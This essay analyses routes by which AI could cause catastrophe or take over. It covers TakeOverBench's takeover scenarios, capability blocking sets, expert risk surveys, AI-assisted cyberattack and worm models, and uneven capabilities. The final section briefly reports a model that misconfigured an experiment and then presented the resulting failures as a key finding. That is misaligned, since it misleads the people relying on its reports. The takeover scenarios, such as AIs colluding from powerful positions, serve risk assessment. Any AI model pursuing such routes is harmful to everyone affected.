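The four scenarios may not be four separate routes, because some of them may be redundant. Suppose one of the two unnamed capabilities in the persuasion scenario is political strategy. Then any system that can follow the persuasion scenario also has all three capabilities for the collusion scenario, and deleting persuasion from the menu would not change which systems are dangerous. The same applies to the weapons scenario. And if either list includes AI development, the self-improvement scenario makes it redundant. The menu could therefore shrink to two routes:

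(AI development) or (long-horizon planning and situational awareness and political strategy).

Even if all four scenarios remain, the two that require the most capabilities hardly affect the risk when capabilities are uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that a system has each capability with probability 0.5, independently. The self-improvement scenario alone gives a 50% chance of an open route. Adding the collusion scenario raises this to 56%, and adding the other two leaves it below 58%. Most of the risk in this example comes from the self-improvement scenario because it requires only one capability.

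There are two reasons to treat the scenarios separately. First, they might require the same capability at different levels, which TakeOverBench doesn't specify. A campaign of mass persuasion might require less political skill than a conspiracy among AIs in government and industry, in which case neither scenario would make the other redundant. Second, the AI has different opportunities in each scenario. In TakeOverBench's *AIs at powerful positions take over by colluding*, several deployed AIs in different roles together bring about a takeover. Keeping AIs out of powerful positions would prevent that, but it would do little to stop an attack with a biological weapon. Someone planning defences might therefore need to consider four scenarios, even if two are enough for testing capabilities.

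### Is self-improvement a route or a repair?

In TakeOverBench's *AI takes over by self-improving*, an AI repeatedly improves itself and so becomes able to act autonomously, acquire resources and gain influence. It then uses these abilities to take over, presumably in a way that resembles one of the other scenarios. Self-improvement would therefore be a way for the AI to fix its weaknesses rather than a fourth route.

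Following the philosopher Nick Bostrom, Barrett and Baum describe one seed AI as a "self-improvement specialist" that is below human level in most respects but has a talent for coding and AI research. Its capabilities are very uneven at first, but if its takeoff succeeds, it ends up ahead of humans in everything.

Whether we call self-improvement a route or a repair matters only if repairs have limits. If self-improvement can fix any weakness, enough skill in AI development leads to every other capability, so a menu that lists AI development as a complete route gives the right answer. Barten, who wrote the site's announcement, has suggested one limit. AI requires algorithms, computing power and data, but self-improvement works only on the algorithms, so the other two might impose a ceiling well below superintelligence.

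Suppose the collusion scenario requires a planning score of 8, and a system scores only 3 but is excellent at AI development and meets the scenario's other requirements. If self-improvement can add at most 3 points to any capability, the system can reach only 6, which is still too low for the scenario. In that case, listing AI development as a route in its own right would wrongly class the system as dangerous. If self-improvement can add 5 points or more, the system can reach the required 8 and the listing is correct.

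The blocking sets also change if a system can repair only some of its weaknesses. A severe enough weakness in planning would rule out the weapons, persuasion and collusion scenarios even for a system that is very good at AI development. Self-improvement could then not lead to any of them, so planning would be a blocking set by itself. A mild weakness would not be enough, because the system could fix it.

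Planning could also be a blocking set for a simpler reason. The site's definition of AI development includes building new AI systems from scratch, which may well require planning over weeks or months. If so, the self-improvement scenario also requires long-horizon planning, though the site doesn't list it, and all four scenarios share that requirement. Alternatively, "AI development" might already include the planning this work involves. The list would then be correct, but its entries would overlap, and a system could hardly score high on AI development and very low on planning.

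Repairing a weakness also takes time. Barrett and Baum distinguish a hard takeoff, which is too fast for people to intervene, from a soft one, which is slow enough for them to take part in. In a soft takeoff, developers could notice that a weakness is disappearing and stop the process before another route becomes possible, but in a hard takeoff, a weakness offers almost no protection once self-improvement begins.

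Some experts treat automated AI research as a danger sign in itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) reports on a two-day workshop on the subject with 20 participants from academia, industry, civil society and policymaking. They reached general agreement on how automated research might create risks, on two thresholds, and on four policy recommendations, including steps for developers to take before reaching those thresholds. Treating it as a danger sign makes sense whether self-improvement is itself a route to catastrophe or a way for a system to gain capabilities it lacks, because either way an assessment of the system's current weaknesses could soon be out of date.

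### What 272 experts expected

AI could also cause catastrophes other than a takeover. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 AI risks, which range from discrimination and false information to weapons and misaligned AI. The 24 categories come from an earlier project that sorted 1,725 risks documented in 74 frameworks.

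The study used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the experts completed all three. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. To forecast each risk's harm over the next five years, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels, from negligible to catastrophic.

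A catastrophic outcome meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democracy. Under "business as usual", with no additional measures against AI risks, the experts' average probability of a catastrophic outcome was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. Among the five most severe risks, the highest averages were 21.5% for dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for weapons and cyberattacks. If governments and organisations took pragmatic and cost-effective measures, the average probability remained above 10% for five risks and was at least 5% for all 24.

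These figures only loosely constrain the chance of at least one catastrophe, which also depends on how the risks are correlated. If each of 18 risks had exactly a 10% probability, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, if they were independent, but only 10% if they all happened together or not at all. The table gives two similar calculations.

| Risks | All independent | Overlapping as much as possible |
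|---|---|---|
| 18 risks at 10% each | 85% | 10% |
| The five most severe, at the experts' own figures | 63% | 21.5% |
| 24 risks at 5% each | 71% | 5% |

The experts' average estimate for one risk was 21.5%, so their averages imply an overall chance of at least that much. The averages don't set a useful upper limit, because ten risks at 10% each would make a catastrophe certain if no two of them could happen together.

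Saeri and colleagues did not ask about the combined probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. MIT Sloan's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026) reports the researchers' advice not to combine the figures, because the categories overlap and the scenarios may interact. For example, an AI that helps someone make a biological weapon could belong under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

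Not every category is a route to catastrophe. "Competitive dynamics", which the experts put at 16.6%, refers to companies and countries taking more risks because they are racing to develop AI. In Burnham's *These are the most urgent AI risks, according to 272 experts*, the study's co-author Peter Slattery calls it "an instrumental risk that creates other risks". In a fault tree, a race would belong below several of the other categories as a common cause, not beside them as an alternative.

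The probabilities may also be unreliable, because the experts were specialists in AI risk with no proven record in forecasting, and people who volunteer for such a survey may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments have produced much lower estimates, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, though for far worse outcomes, such as 800 million deaths.

The survey shows how much the list of routes depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Environmental harm was one of the five risks that stayed above 10% with pragmatic measures, and one expert attributed it to the energy that data centres and large models consume. Such harm requires AI to be widely used, but no AI system has to plan ahead or understand its situation, so the blocking sets for the takeover scenarios would not prevent it.

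### What a count of routes can establish

Those lists differ in what they count and in the outcome they are about.

| List | Outcome | Entries |
|---|---|---|
| Barrett and Baum | A major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence | Six conditions, all necessary, with alternatives beneath them |
| Sotala | Serious global damage with at least ten million deaths, or world domination | Alternatives that combine into scenarios |
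| TakeOverBench | AI takeover | Four scenarios with required capabilities |
| Saeri and colleagues | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm | 24 overlapping categories of risk |

Even for a single list, the number of routes depends on how finely the categories are divided, so a higher count doesn't mean the danger is greater. Sotala's table has two levels of strategic advantage, four broad sources of capability, three broad ways to gain autonomy, and two options for the number of AIs (one or several), which makes 48 combinations. The table also divides the sources of capability and the ways to gain autonomy into nine items each, and counting those instead gives 324.

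Splitting a route into several inflates the estimated risk only if the analyst treats the pieces as independent. Suppose a route requires hacking and planning, and a system has each skill with probability 50%, so the route is open with probability 25%. An analyst might list this as four routes, one for attacking each of four power grids, although all four require exactly the same skills. Treating them as independent gives a risk of 68%, but the true figure is still 25% because the four routes are always open or closed together.

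A more useful number than the count of routes is how many of them have no requirement in common. A blocking set needs at least one capability from each such route, so this number is a minimum for its size. The TakeOverBench menu contains two routes with nothing in common, self-improvement and collusion, and its smallest blocking sets do have two members. Replacing the weapons scenario with fifty scenarios for fifty different weapons wouldn't change either number, provided that they all still required planning and situational awareness. (The minimum isn't always achievable. Any two routes in an "any two of three" menu share a capability, but it still takes two missing capabilities to close them all.)

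A larger collection of routes may come from Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute's *Solving the Right Problem*, a systematic review of how researchers think AI could cause human extinction or permanently destroy humanity's potential. The three organisations registered their method in advance, searched academic databases and the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, and then asked experts what they had missed. At that stage they had not finished reviewing the candidate documents, and had yet to count the threat models or develop a system for classifying them.

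The review excludes documents that only cite somebody else's threat model, which should stop it from counting a popular scenario once for every mention. It may still count one route as two when researchers describe it in different amounts of detail. Comparing the scenarios' requirements would help identify duplicates, but Otto, whose organisation is one of the three, wrote in January 2026 that researchers still had to work out which capabilities each scenario requires and at what level.

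How the requirements compare depends on how finely people divide up the capabilities. "Long-horizon planning" appears in three of the four takeover scenarios, and the site's definition treats it as one general ability by including the application of planning skills to new settings. But if planning a cyberattack and planning a political campaign are separate skills, a system could be very bad at the first and good at the second. Testing only the first might then suggest that the system can't carry out the weapons, persuasion or collusion scenarios, when it could in fact carry out the collusion scenario.

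## Do real attack routes gain from AI in different ways?

Cyberattacks are the best-measured example of alternative routes that each need several steps. Criminals make many attempts, so researchers have some records to study, and developers already test AI models on hacking tasks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine risk models, each for one kind of attacker, target and method. The project came from SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, and several partner institutions.

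Each model multiplies four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes. The chance of success is the product of the chances of succeeding at each step, because the attack fails if any step fails. Each model is therefore a strict route with probabilities instead of thresholds. The steps come from MITRE ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue that sorts attackers' behaviour into 14 "tactics", such as getting into a network or taking data out of it.

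Some steps contain alternatives. If an attacker can try two techniques that each work 30% of the time, independently, the step succeeds 51% of the time, compared with 30% if the attacker has to pick one. Murray and colleagues use both rules, but otherwise give each scenario only one path. Most route switching would therefore have to happen between the nine models, which they estimate separately.

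### From test scores to damage

The models use two tests of AI hacking ability. Cybench has 40 tasks from hacking competitions, and BountyBench uses real software flaws from programmes that pay people to report them. Murray and colleagues matched each uncertain factor with one of the tests, then asked experts what the factor's value would be if attackers had an AI that could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

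Nine cybersecurity experts did this for one scenario, ransomware attacks on small firms. Each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, so the researchers used five simulated experts for the other eight scenarios. The AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 played all five, each with a different professional background. The researchers compared three situations: no useful AI, the best AI of October 2025, and an AI that can solve the hardest tasks in both tests.

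This method smooths out uneven abilities before they enter the models. The best system on BountyBench solved five of the 47 tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st in difficulty, counting from the easiest. Murray and colleagues added up those ranks and treated the system as one that could solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

### Results for the nine scenarios

| Scenario | Attacker | Estimated effect of October 2025 AI |
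|---|---|---|
| Phishing and invoice fraud | An amateur | Largest rise in risk, with many more attacks |
| Data theft using bought passwords | One to three people | Higher risk, with many more attacks but no better chance of success |
| Stealing passwords to sell | One to three people | Higher risk, although some factors fell |
| Flooding a service with traffic | A criminal group | Higher risk, although some factors fell |
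| Ransomware, small firm | A criminal group | Higher risk, with more attackers and many more successes |
| Ransomware, large firm | A criminal group | Lower risk, partly because of smaller ransoms |
| Sabotage of a smaller power company | A state-level team | Higher risk |
| Sabotage of a larger power company | A state-level team | Higher risk, but little help yet with the hardest technical work |
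| Espionage against a weapons maker | A leading state | Lower risk, with a fall in all four factors |

Estimated risk rose in seven of the nine scenarios, and it rose further with an AI that could solve the hardest test tasks. No single factor explained the changes across the scenarios, and AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest contributor. The simulated experts thought extra attempts would attract the police and need more infrastructure than many groups have.

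Five steps had the most influence on the chance of success: getting in, running malicious code, gaining higher privileges, spreading through the network, and doing the final damage. The pattern varied a good deal between scenarios. Getting in was among the steps that gained most in many of them, but in others its estimated chance of success fell.

The two falls in overall risk may not be real. The simulated experts argued that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, which is plausible. But they also gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline estimates, which lowers the average when the baseline includes a small chance of a very high value. Risk rose in the other seven of the nine scenarios, but that share isn't an estimate for cyberattacks in general, because Murray and colleagues included only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference.

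### Why the same AI helps some attacks more than others

In the scenario with small firms, for example, an attempt without AI has a 6.4% chance of technical success, meaning that the attackers both steal the firm's data and lock it. The table lists the five steps for which the researchers asked how much AI would help, and shows how the overall chance would change if AI made one of them certain to succeed.

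| Step | Chance of success without AI | Overall chance if this step always worked |
|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 10.7% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 12.8% |
| Gaining higher privileges | 70% | 9.1% |
| Spreading through the network | 65% | 9.8% |
| Locking the data | 80% | 8.0% |

Attackers already manage to lock data four times in five, so perfect skill at that step would raise their overall chance of success by only a quarter, while perfect skill at running code would double it. The same improvement in AI can therefore matter a lot in one scenario and very little in another, depending on which steps are already easy.

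How much an attack route gains from AI also depends on whether AI can improve its hard steps. Suppose a firm divides up its network so well that attackers can spread through it only 5% of the time. The attack's overall chance of success is then about 0.5%, and an AI that made every other step certain would raise it only to 5%. The simulated experts thought better AI wouldn't remove this kind of barrier.

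Some limits on attackers aren't technical. Several of the human experts said the hardest part of entering the ransomware business is being accepted by an established group, which can require a deposit and a reputation. The experts disagreed about whether an AI that is excellent at hacking would also be good at negotiating a ransom. One argument was that abilities used to rise together in AI models, but newer training methods can produce a model that is very strong technically yet not much better at writing than earlier models.

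Only about 30% of victims pay after a technically successful attack, which limits the criminals' income much more than it limits the harm. The expected cost of a successful attack is about $815,000, of which $650,000 is for recovery, so if every victim refused to pay, the cost would fall by only a fifth.

Because the factors are multiplied, a gain in one can also offset a loss in another within a single route. In the baseline, ten criminal groups make 200 attempts each, for a total of about 128 successes a year. If they made twice as many attempts at half the success rate, the total would be the same. Similarly, doubling the chance of success at one step makes up for halving it at another. This works only because these attackers are unreliable at each step rather than completely incapable of it.

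### How far to trust the numbers

Murray and colleagues call their results illustrative and advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. In the one scenario that both groups assessed, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average. But the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower, and the two groups' estimates of the increase in total risk could differ by more than a factor of ten. The simulated experts' range for yearly damage in this scenario with October 2025 AI was also wide, from about $9 million to $1.7 billion.

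The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get past an AI's safeguards. They multiply the chances of success at each step with only limited information about how success at one step affects success at another, and they cover only some of the possible attacks.

All nine models depend on the same two technical tests, which is their biggest weakness for studying uneven capabilities. Neither test measures persuasion, so even the phishing estimates are based on an AI's hacking scores. The models therefore can't show what would happen if an AI became much more persuasive but no better at hacking. They support the claim that attacks have different bottlenecks more strongly than the claim that different AI capabilities make different attacks possible.

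The list of steps gives some support to the second claim. The ransomware scenarios require the attacker to spread through a network, but the phishing scenario doesn't, so an AI that was useless at this step could still help with phishing. But many of the scenarios require the attacker to get into a network. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, note that one capability may make a whole set of routes possible, in which case safeguards can focus on that capability.

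### What 832 attackers asked for

Records of real misuse show what attackers want from AI, but not what they could do without it. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to classify. They found 482 different techniques across all 14 tactics, and the median account used Claude for 16 of them.

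Most of the activity was preparation. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware and 84% used it to help avoid defences, but only 54 accounts, or 6.5%, used it to move through a victim's network. The other 778 may have done this themselves, used another tool, or never got that far, so we can't infer that they lacked the ability.

Attackers used so many techniques that they were clearly combining them in different ways, but Guru and colleagues did not test whether different combinations led to the same harm. Two attackers might use different techniques because they are taking different routes to the same goal, or because they have different goals, such as stealing passwords and spying on a government.

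Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds points for the attacker's profile, the AI's contribution, and the actual or possible impact. They added the points because multiplying them would give a score of zero whenever one part was missing, and they wanted to notice someone who had built working malware even if there was no known victim. The score measures how much attention a case deserves, not how likely an attack is to succeed. They designed the score to be compensatory, so it is not evidence of whether attacks themselves are compensatory.

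The number of techniques an account used correlated only weakly with its risk score (0.27), as did technical skill (0.28). Accounts that used Claude to move through networks averaged 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all accounts. The highest score, 100, went to a group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in November 2025. That group used 30 techniques, fewer than several low-risk accounts.

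Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to the software the group built around Claude, which let Claude carry out many stages of an attack in sequence with little human help. If they are right, the ability to link steps could be a shared requirement for attacks that AI carries out by itself. But one campaign is weak evidence for that, and a human attacker can link the steps without AI.

### A route with one main bottleneck

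Computer worms are a clearer case of a single capability deciding the outcome. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti (2026), in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, studied worms that destroy or lock data. They argue that the main bottleneck is developing an "elite exploit", code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. They consider this substantially harder than all the other work on such a worm combined.

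Halstead and Righetti's best evidence is the leak of elite exploits that a hacking group stole from the US National Security Agency and published in April 2017. By the end of June, North Korea had used them in the WannaCry worm and Russia had used them in NotPetya. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry did about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. These are the only major worm attacks since 2009 in the dataset they use, so it looks as if the attackers had lacked only the exploits.

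Writing the rest of the worm could be a second bottleneck for less skilled attackers. Many amateur hackers presumably wanted to release such a worm, and they had access to the same leaked code. But only states managed it before most computers had been updated, and even WannaCry was full of errors.

Elite exploits may not be necessary either. Reviewers of the study suggested that a worm might do similar damage by combining many weaker exploits, by relying on users to take some action, or by changing its own code to get past defences. Each of these would be a separate route. The 2017 leak is good evidence about the route that WannaCry and NotPetya took, but it doesn't rule out that an AI without this skill could help with a destructive worm that takes another route.

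The risk of a destructive worm depends on motive as well as skill. Halstead and Righetti estimate a 99% chance that at least one amateur would release one in a given year, if able to. For the most capable states, they estimate 3%, although the median expert in their survey said 35%. On their estimates, the states most able to release such a worm mostly don't want to. Most of the people who are most willing lack the skill, and an AI that supplied it would make them able to release one.

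When survey respondents assumed that AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months, their median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Only 17 to 21 people answered each wave, so this is a rough guide. The survey also predates Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which Halstead and Righetti describe as a dramatic improvement in exploit development. They find it hard to rule out that a freely available model at that level, without safeguards, would help hackers as much as respondents were asked to assume.

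They contrast worms with espionage and attacks on infrastructure, which need a much broader set of capabilities. Better exploit development alone should therefore raise the risk from worms more than the risk from the other two. This contrast is stronger evidence that routes gain differently from AI than the differences between the nine SaferAI scenarios, because it rests partly on what happened when attackers obtained the missing capability.

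### Do attackers switch when a route closes?

There are signs that they do. Ransomware groups used to depend on locking a victim's data, which works badly against a firm with good backups. According to the security company Arctic Wolf, quoted by Murray and colleagues, criminals turned to stealing data as firms got better at recovering. The well-known group Cl0p used to do both, but now increasingly just steals the data and threatens to publish it. This route is simpler and skips a step that has become less useful.

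Attackers have also become faster. The typical time between breaking in and launching ransomware fell from 4.5 days in 2022 to less than 24 hours in 2023. The security company Secureworks thinks this is probably because defenders got better at spotting the early signs, so criminals moved to quicker and simpler attacks. But it also suggests that the newer attackers may be less skilled, in which case the drop would reflect who was attacking rather than a change of route.

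Other evidence has the same problem. After police disrupted the ransomware group LockBit in 2024, the number of groups naming victims rose from 43 to 68. Some of LockBit's partners may have moved elsewhere, but the count doesn't show how many. In Guru and colleagues' data, requests for help with phishing and building tools became less common over the year, while work inside victims' networks became more common. This change is across all banned accounts, so it could come from new attackers or better detection.

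Attackers can also prepare an alternative in advance. As well as using the stolen exploits, NotPetya could spread within an organisation using passwords it found on infected computers, so it reached machines that already had the update blocking those exploits.

Computer worms are an example in the other direction. Between 1998 and 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected thousands to tens of millions of computers. Better security then made this much harder, and major worms by individuals largely disappeared. Some of those hackers may have moved on to other crimes, but they don't seem to have found another way to release worms on that scale. Attackers apparently switch routes when they can reach another one, and a general improvement in security can close many routes at once.

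### Ordinary crime and catastrophe

Cybercrime probably makes offsetting look easier than it would be for a catastrophe, partly because criminals can make up for poor reliability with many attempts. A criminal group that tries 200 times a year can tolerate a 6.4% success rate. Someone attempting a catastrophe may not get that many tries. With only three attempts at the same rate, they would have an 18% chance of succeeding at least once, and they would learn much less from failure.

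Partial success also matters more in crime than in attempts to cause mass deaths. A group that steals data but fails to lock it can still demand money, and the victim must pay for the clean-up. Damage from many small attacks adds up, too. A half-completed plan to cause mass deaths might kill no one, although it could still do serious damage of another kind.

Criminals are flexible about their goals as well as their methods. A thief who can't extort a hospital can defraud a builder instead and still make money, so criminals have many more options than someone who wants one particular catastrophic result. North Korea's WannaCry worm collected only about $250,000 in ransom, while the country's targeted thefts have brought in far more, including up to $1.5 billion from a single cryptocurrency exchange. Those thefts are a better way to raise money than a worm, but they are not a substitute for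 one if the goal is worldwide disruption.

Destructive worms are the closest of these cases to a catastrophe, since one release can do enormous damage. WannaCry stopped locking new computers after seven hours because its code accidentally contained an off switch. Halstead and Righetti estimate that worst-case versions of the two 2017 worms could have caused around $100 billion in damage, roughly the financial threshold for a catastrophe in the survey of 272 experts. Worms are also the route where a single missing capability seems to have mattered most. Ordinary criminals change methods easily, but the worm cases give us reason not to assume that an AI system could get round its weaknesses as easily on the way to a catastrophe.

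## Do uneven capabilities make catastrophe less likely, or bring it sooner?

Some writers on AI risk argue that more uneven, or "jagged", capabilities make catastrophe less likely, because an AI with serious gaps should find it harder to take over than one that is good at everything. Critics reply that jaggedness brings the danger sooner, because an AI might take over using a single superhuman ability, such as persuasion or hacking, long before it surpasses people at everything else.

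Others think neither claim is justified, because nobody knows whether the requirements for catastrophe are mostly conjunctive (all must be met) or mostly disjunctive (meeting any one is enough). If they are more disjunctive than people think, low scores in some areas could be falsely reassuring, because catastrophe may not require strength in those areas. If they are more conjunctive, uneven capabilities are reassuring, especially if AI systems are weak at something essential that nobody has thought to measure.

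### Uneven compared with what?

Part of the disagreement arises because people compare uneven systems with different alternatives. If more capability never closes a route, as assumed before, a system that scores 9 on capability A and 3 on capability B is at least as safe as one that scores 9 on both, because the stronger system can follow every route the uneven one can. The uneven system is also at least as dangerous as one that scores 3 on both, because it can follow every route the weaker system can.

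Uneven capabilities therefore seem to reduce risk when compared with a system that lacks the weaknesses, and to increase it when compared with one that lacks the strengths. Both comparisons hold regardless of which routes to catastrophe exist. It is harder to compare an uneven system with an even one that has the same average capability.

### When danger begins

It helps to think of capabilities as arriving at different times. A route opens when the last of its requirements arrives, and danger begins when the first route opens. If a(j) is the year in which capability j arrives, danger begins in year

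min over routes r of [ max over requirements j of r of a(j) ].

Suppose six capabilities arrive as follows.

| Capability | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year of arrival | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

If the routes are (A and F), (B and D) and (C and E), they open in years 9, 6 and 8, so danger begins in year 6. If all six capabilities had arrived together at their average arrival time of 4.8 years, danger would have begun then, so unevenness delays it by more than a year. But if (A and C) is also a route, danger begins in year 3, and unevenness brings it forward by almost two years.

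The order in which capabilities arrive matters as much as which routes exist. If the original three routes stay the same but C arrives in year 6 and D in year 3, the arrival times are exactly as spread out as before, yet the route that requires B and D now opens in year 3.

Only A, B and C arrive before the average, so a route opens early only if it needs no other capabilities. Three of the 15 possible pairs meet this condition, as does one of the 20 possible sets of three, but no set of four can. The table shows how likely unevenness is to bring danger forward if the menu is a random selection of different routes of the same length.

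| Number of routes | Two requirements each | Three requirements each | Four requirements each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 5% | 0% |
| 3 | 52% | 15% | 0% |
| 5 | 74% | 25% | 0% |
| 10 | 98% | 50% | 0% |

So the critics are probably right if there are many short routes, and wrong if there are only a few long ones.

### Sooner and less likely

An uneven system can also become dangerous sooner yet be less likely to cause a catastrophe by a given year. When (A and C) is one of the routes, the uneven system's four routes open in years 3, 6, 8 and 9, while the even system's all open at 4.8 years. Suppose each open route independently carries a 1% chance of catastrophe a year. By year 10, the chance that the system has caused a catastrophe is 13% for the uneven system and 19% for the even one, because the even system has more routes open from year 4.8 to year 9.

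The comparison reverses if the yearly risk is 1% whenever at least one route is open, however many are open. The uneven system then has a 7% chance of catastrophe by year 10, and the even one 5%. This second assumption suits a determined attacker who will use any available route, so only the time when the first route opens matters. The first assumption is better if different people, with different skills and aims, attempt different routes.

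An early start also leaves less time to prepare. But only one route is open between years 3 and 6, so defenders who know which one can concentrate on it.

If A is skill at AI research, its early arrival could speed up all the other capabilities. Suppose it halves the remaining wait for each of them. D then arrives in year 3.5 instead of year 6, so even with the original three routes, danger begins in year 3.5, sooner than it does for the system with even capabilities. An AI that is unusually good at coding and AI research is therefore more worrying than one that is equally uneven in some other way.

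### Measuring jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure unevenness. For each task, they subtract the human average from the AI model's score and divide by the human standard deviation, which puts all the tasks on one scale. They cap extreme scores, for example at 3 standard deviations from the human average. The *jaggedness index* is the standard deviation of these adjusted scores across tasks, so a model with the same adjusted score on every task has an index of zero, however far above or below the human average it is.

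The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, illustrate the index with two of the company's models and two tasks.

| Model | Competition maths | Visual puzzles | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 above human average | 1.02 below | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 above | 0.47 above | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both tasks, and it is less jagged because it improved more at the one where the older model was weaker. Two tasks are far too few to show a general trend, and Morris and colleagues present the numbers only as an illustration.

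The index can't measure how dangerous a system is, because it doesn't depend on which tasks the system is good at. A model that is excellent at hacking and poor at poetry gets the same score as one with the reverse profile. The cap also hides differences far above human level. With a cap of 3, a model that is 3 standard deviations above people at one task and 10 above them at another counts as perfectly even, though some routes to catastrophe may require the higher level. Morris and colleagues also propose publishing the full profile, which is more useful for judging these routes.

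They argue that uneven capabilities could make AI either safer or more dangerous. A system with very uneven capabilities may be a specialist that can't carry out a complex plan without human help, which makes loss of control less likely. But a system with superhuman skill in a narrow field and little common sense could be more prone to accidents and misuse. They think complex catastrophic acts rarely depend on one narrow skill, so it may be a warning sign when a model's weakest abilities improve.

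That warning sign is imperfect because a route is limited by the weakest ability it requires, which may not be the model's weakest overall. A model's lowest score might be on visual puzzles, for example, which wouldn't hinder a route that runs entirely through computer networks.

### Do AI capabilities rise together?

AI models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories and 0.79 between benchmarks from the same category. Some pairs of benchmarks had only five models in common, so the correlations for individual pairs are rough.

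Statisticians summarise such patterns with a *general factor*, a single underlying quantity that accounts for as much of the variation between models as possible. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports that one factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. Part of that 75% could reflect age, since newer models tend to beat older ones at everything, but *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds an even larger share, 79.4%, among frontier models alone.

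Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports signs of a smaller second factor, on the edge of statistical significance. Models that score high on it are good at agentic tasks, in which they act in a series of steps, but bad at vision and maths. The name "Claudiness" comes from Anthropic's Claude models, which often had this profile. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) likewise finds that a single number for each model predicts its benchmark scores well, but that some models specialise.

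Other tests give less support to a single factor. *GENSTRAT* (2026) measures strategic reasoning across 50 games, and one factor accounts for only 38% of the variation. It also describes each game by five features, but for two of the strongest models these explain only about a third of the variation in results from game to game, so success at one game is a poor guide to success at a similar one. The high shares in other studies may partly reflect the choice of benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation* treats its own result as a sign that many popular benchmarks measure the same thing.

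A model's capabilities can be uneven even when there is a strong general factor across models. Krakauer (2026) points out in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that psychologists use "general intelligence" to describe correlations between abilities, not the number of abilities someone has. Suppose three models score 60, 80 and 100 on maths and 5, 10 and 15 on planning. The scores are perfectly correlated, but all three models are far better at maths than at planning. Capabilities that improve together can therefore reach dangerous levels at different times.

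If a single general factor explained every capability, route switching would hardly matter. Each capability, and therefore each route, would become available when that factor reached a certain level. The easiest route would open first for every developer, and any system that could follow a harder route could also follow the easiest one. Removing the other routes therefore wouldn't change which systems were dangerous. Having several routes matters for offsetting only to the extent that systems differ in *which* capabilities they have.

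Leading models do differ in this way, though not hugely on benchmarks. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on maths and 164 on software engineering, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 scores 167 on software engineering. Epoch AI's index sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5, released about 14 months later, at 150. At that pace, the six-point gap between Astra's two scores is worth about four months of progress.

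None of these analyses covers persuasion or political strategy in any depth, so whether those rise with the general factor is still unclear.

### Where AI is still weak

In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) judges Anthropic's newest model to be "almost" as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do with a computer. Mollick still finds important areas where it falls well behind, but says these gaps are harder to describe now that they are no longer simple errors and invented facts.

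OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed research tasks without human help. Between August and October, the estimate was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026). Both tasks are ordinary parts of AI development, so a single item on a list of capabilities can include tasks with very different success rates.

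Epoch AI's tests suggest that the remaining weaknesses lie in tasks that call for judgement. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) graded models by the standards that Epoch AI applies to its employees. The two best models in October met 65% of the criteria on average, which was not enough to pass. Models did better at well-defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at those that called for judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs produced no answer, then reported these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) later tested six models, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, and none of them met the standard either.

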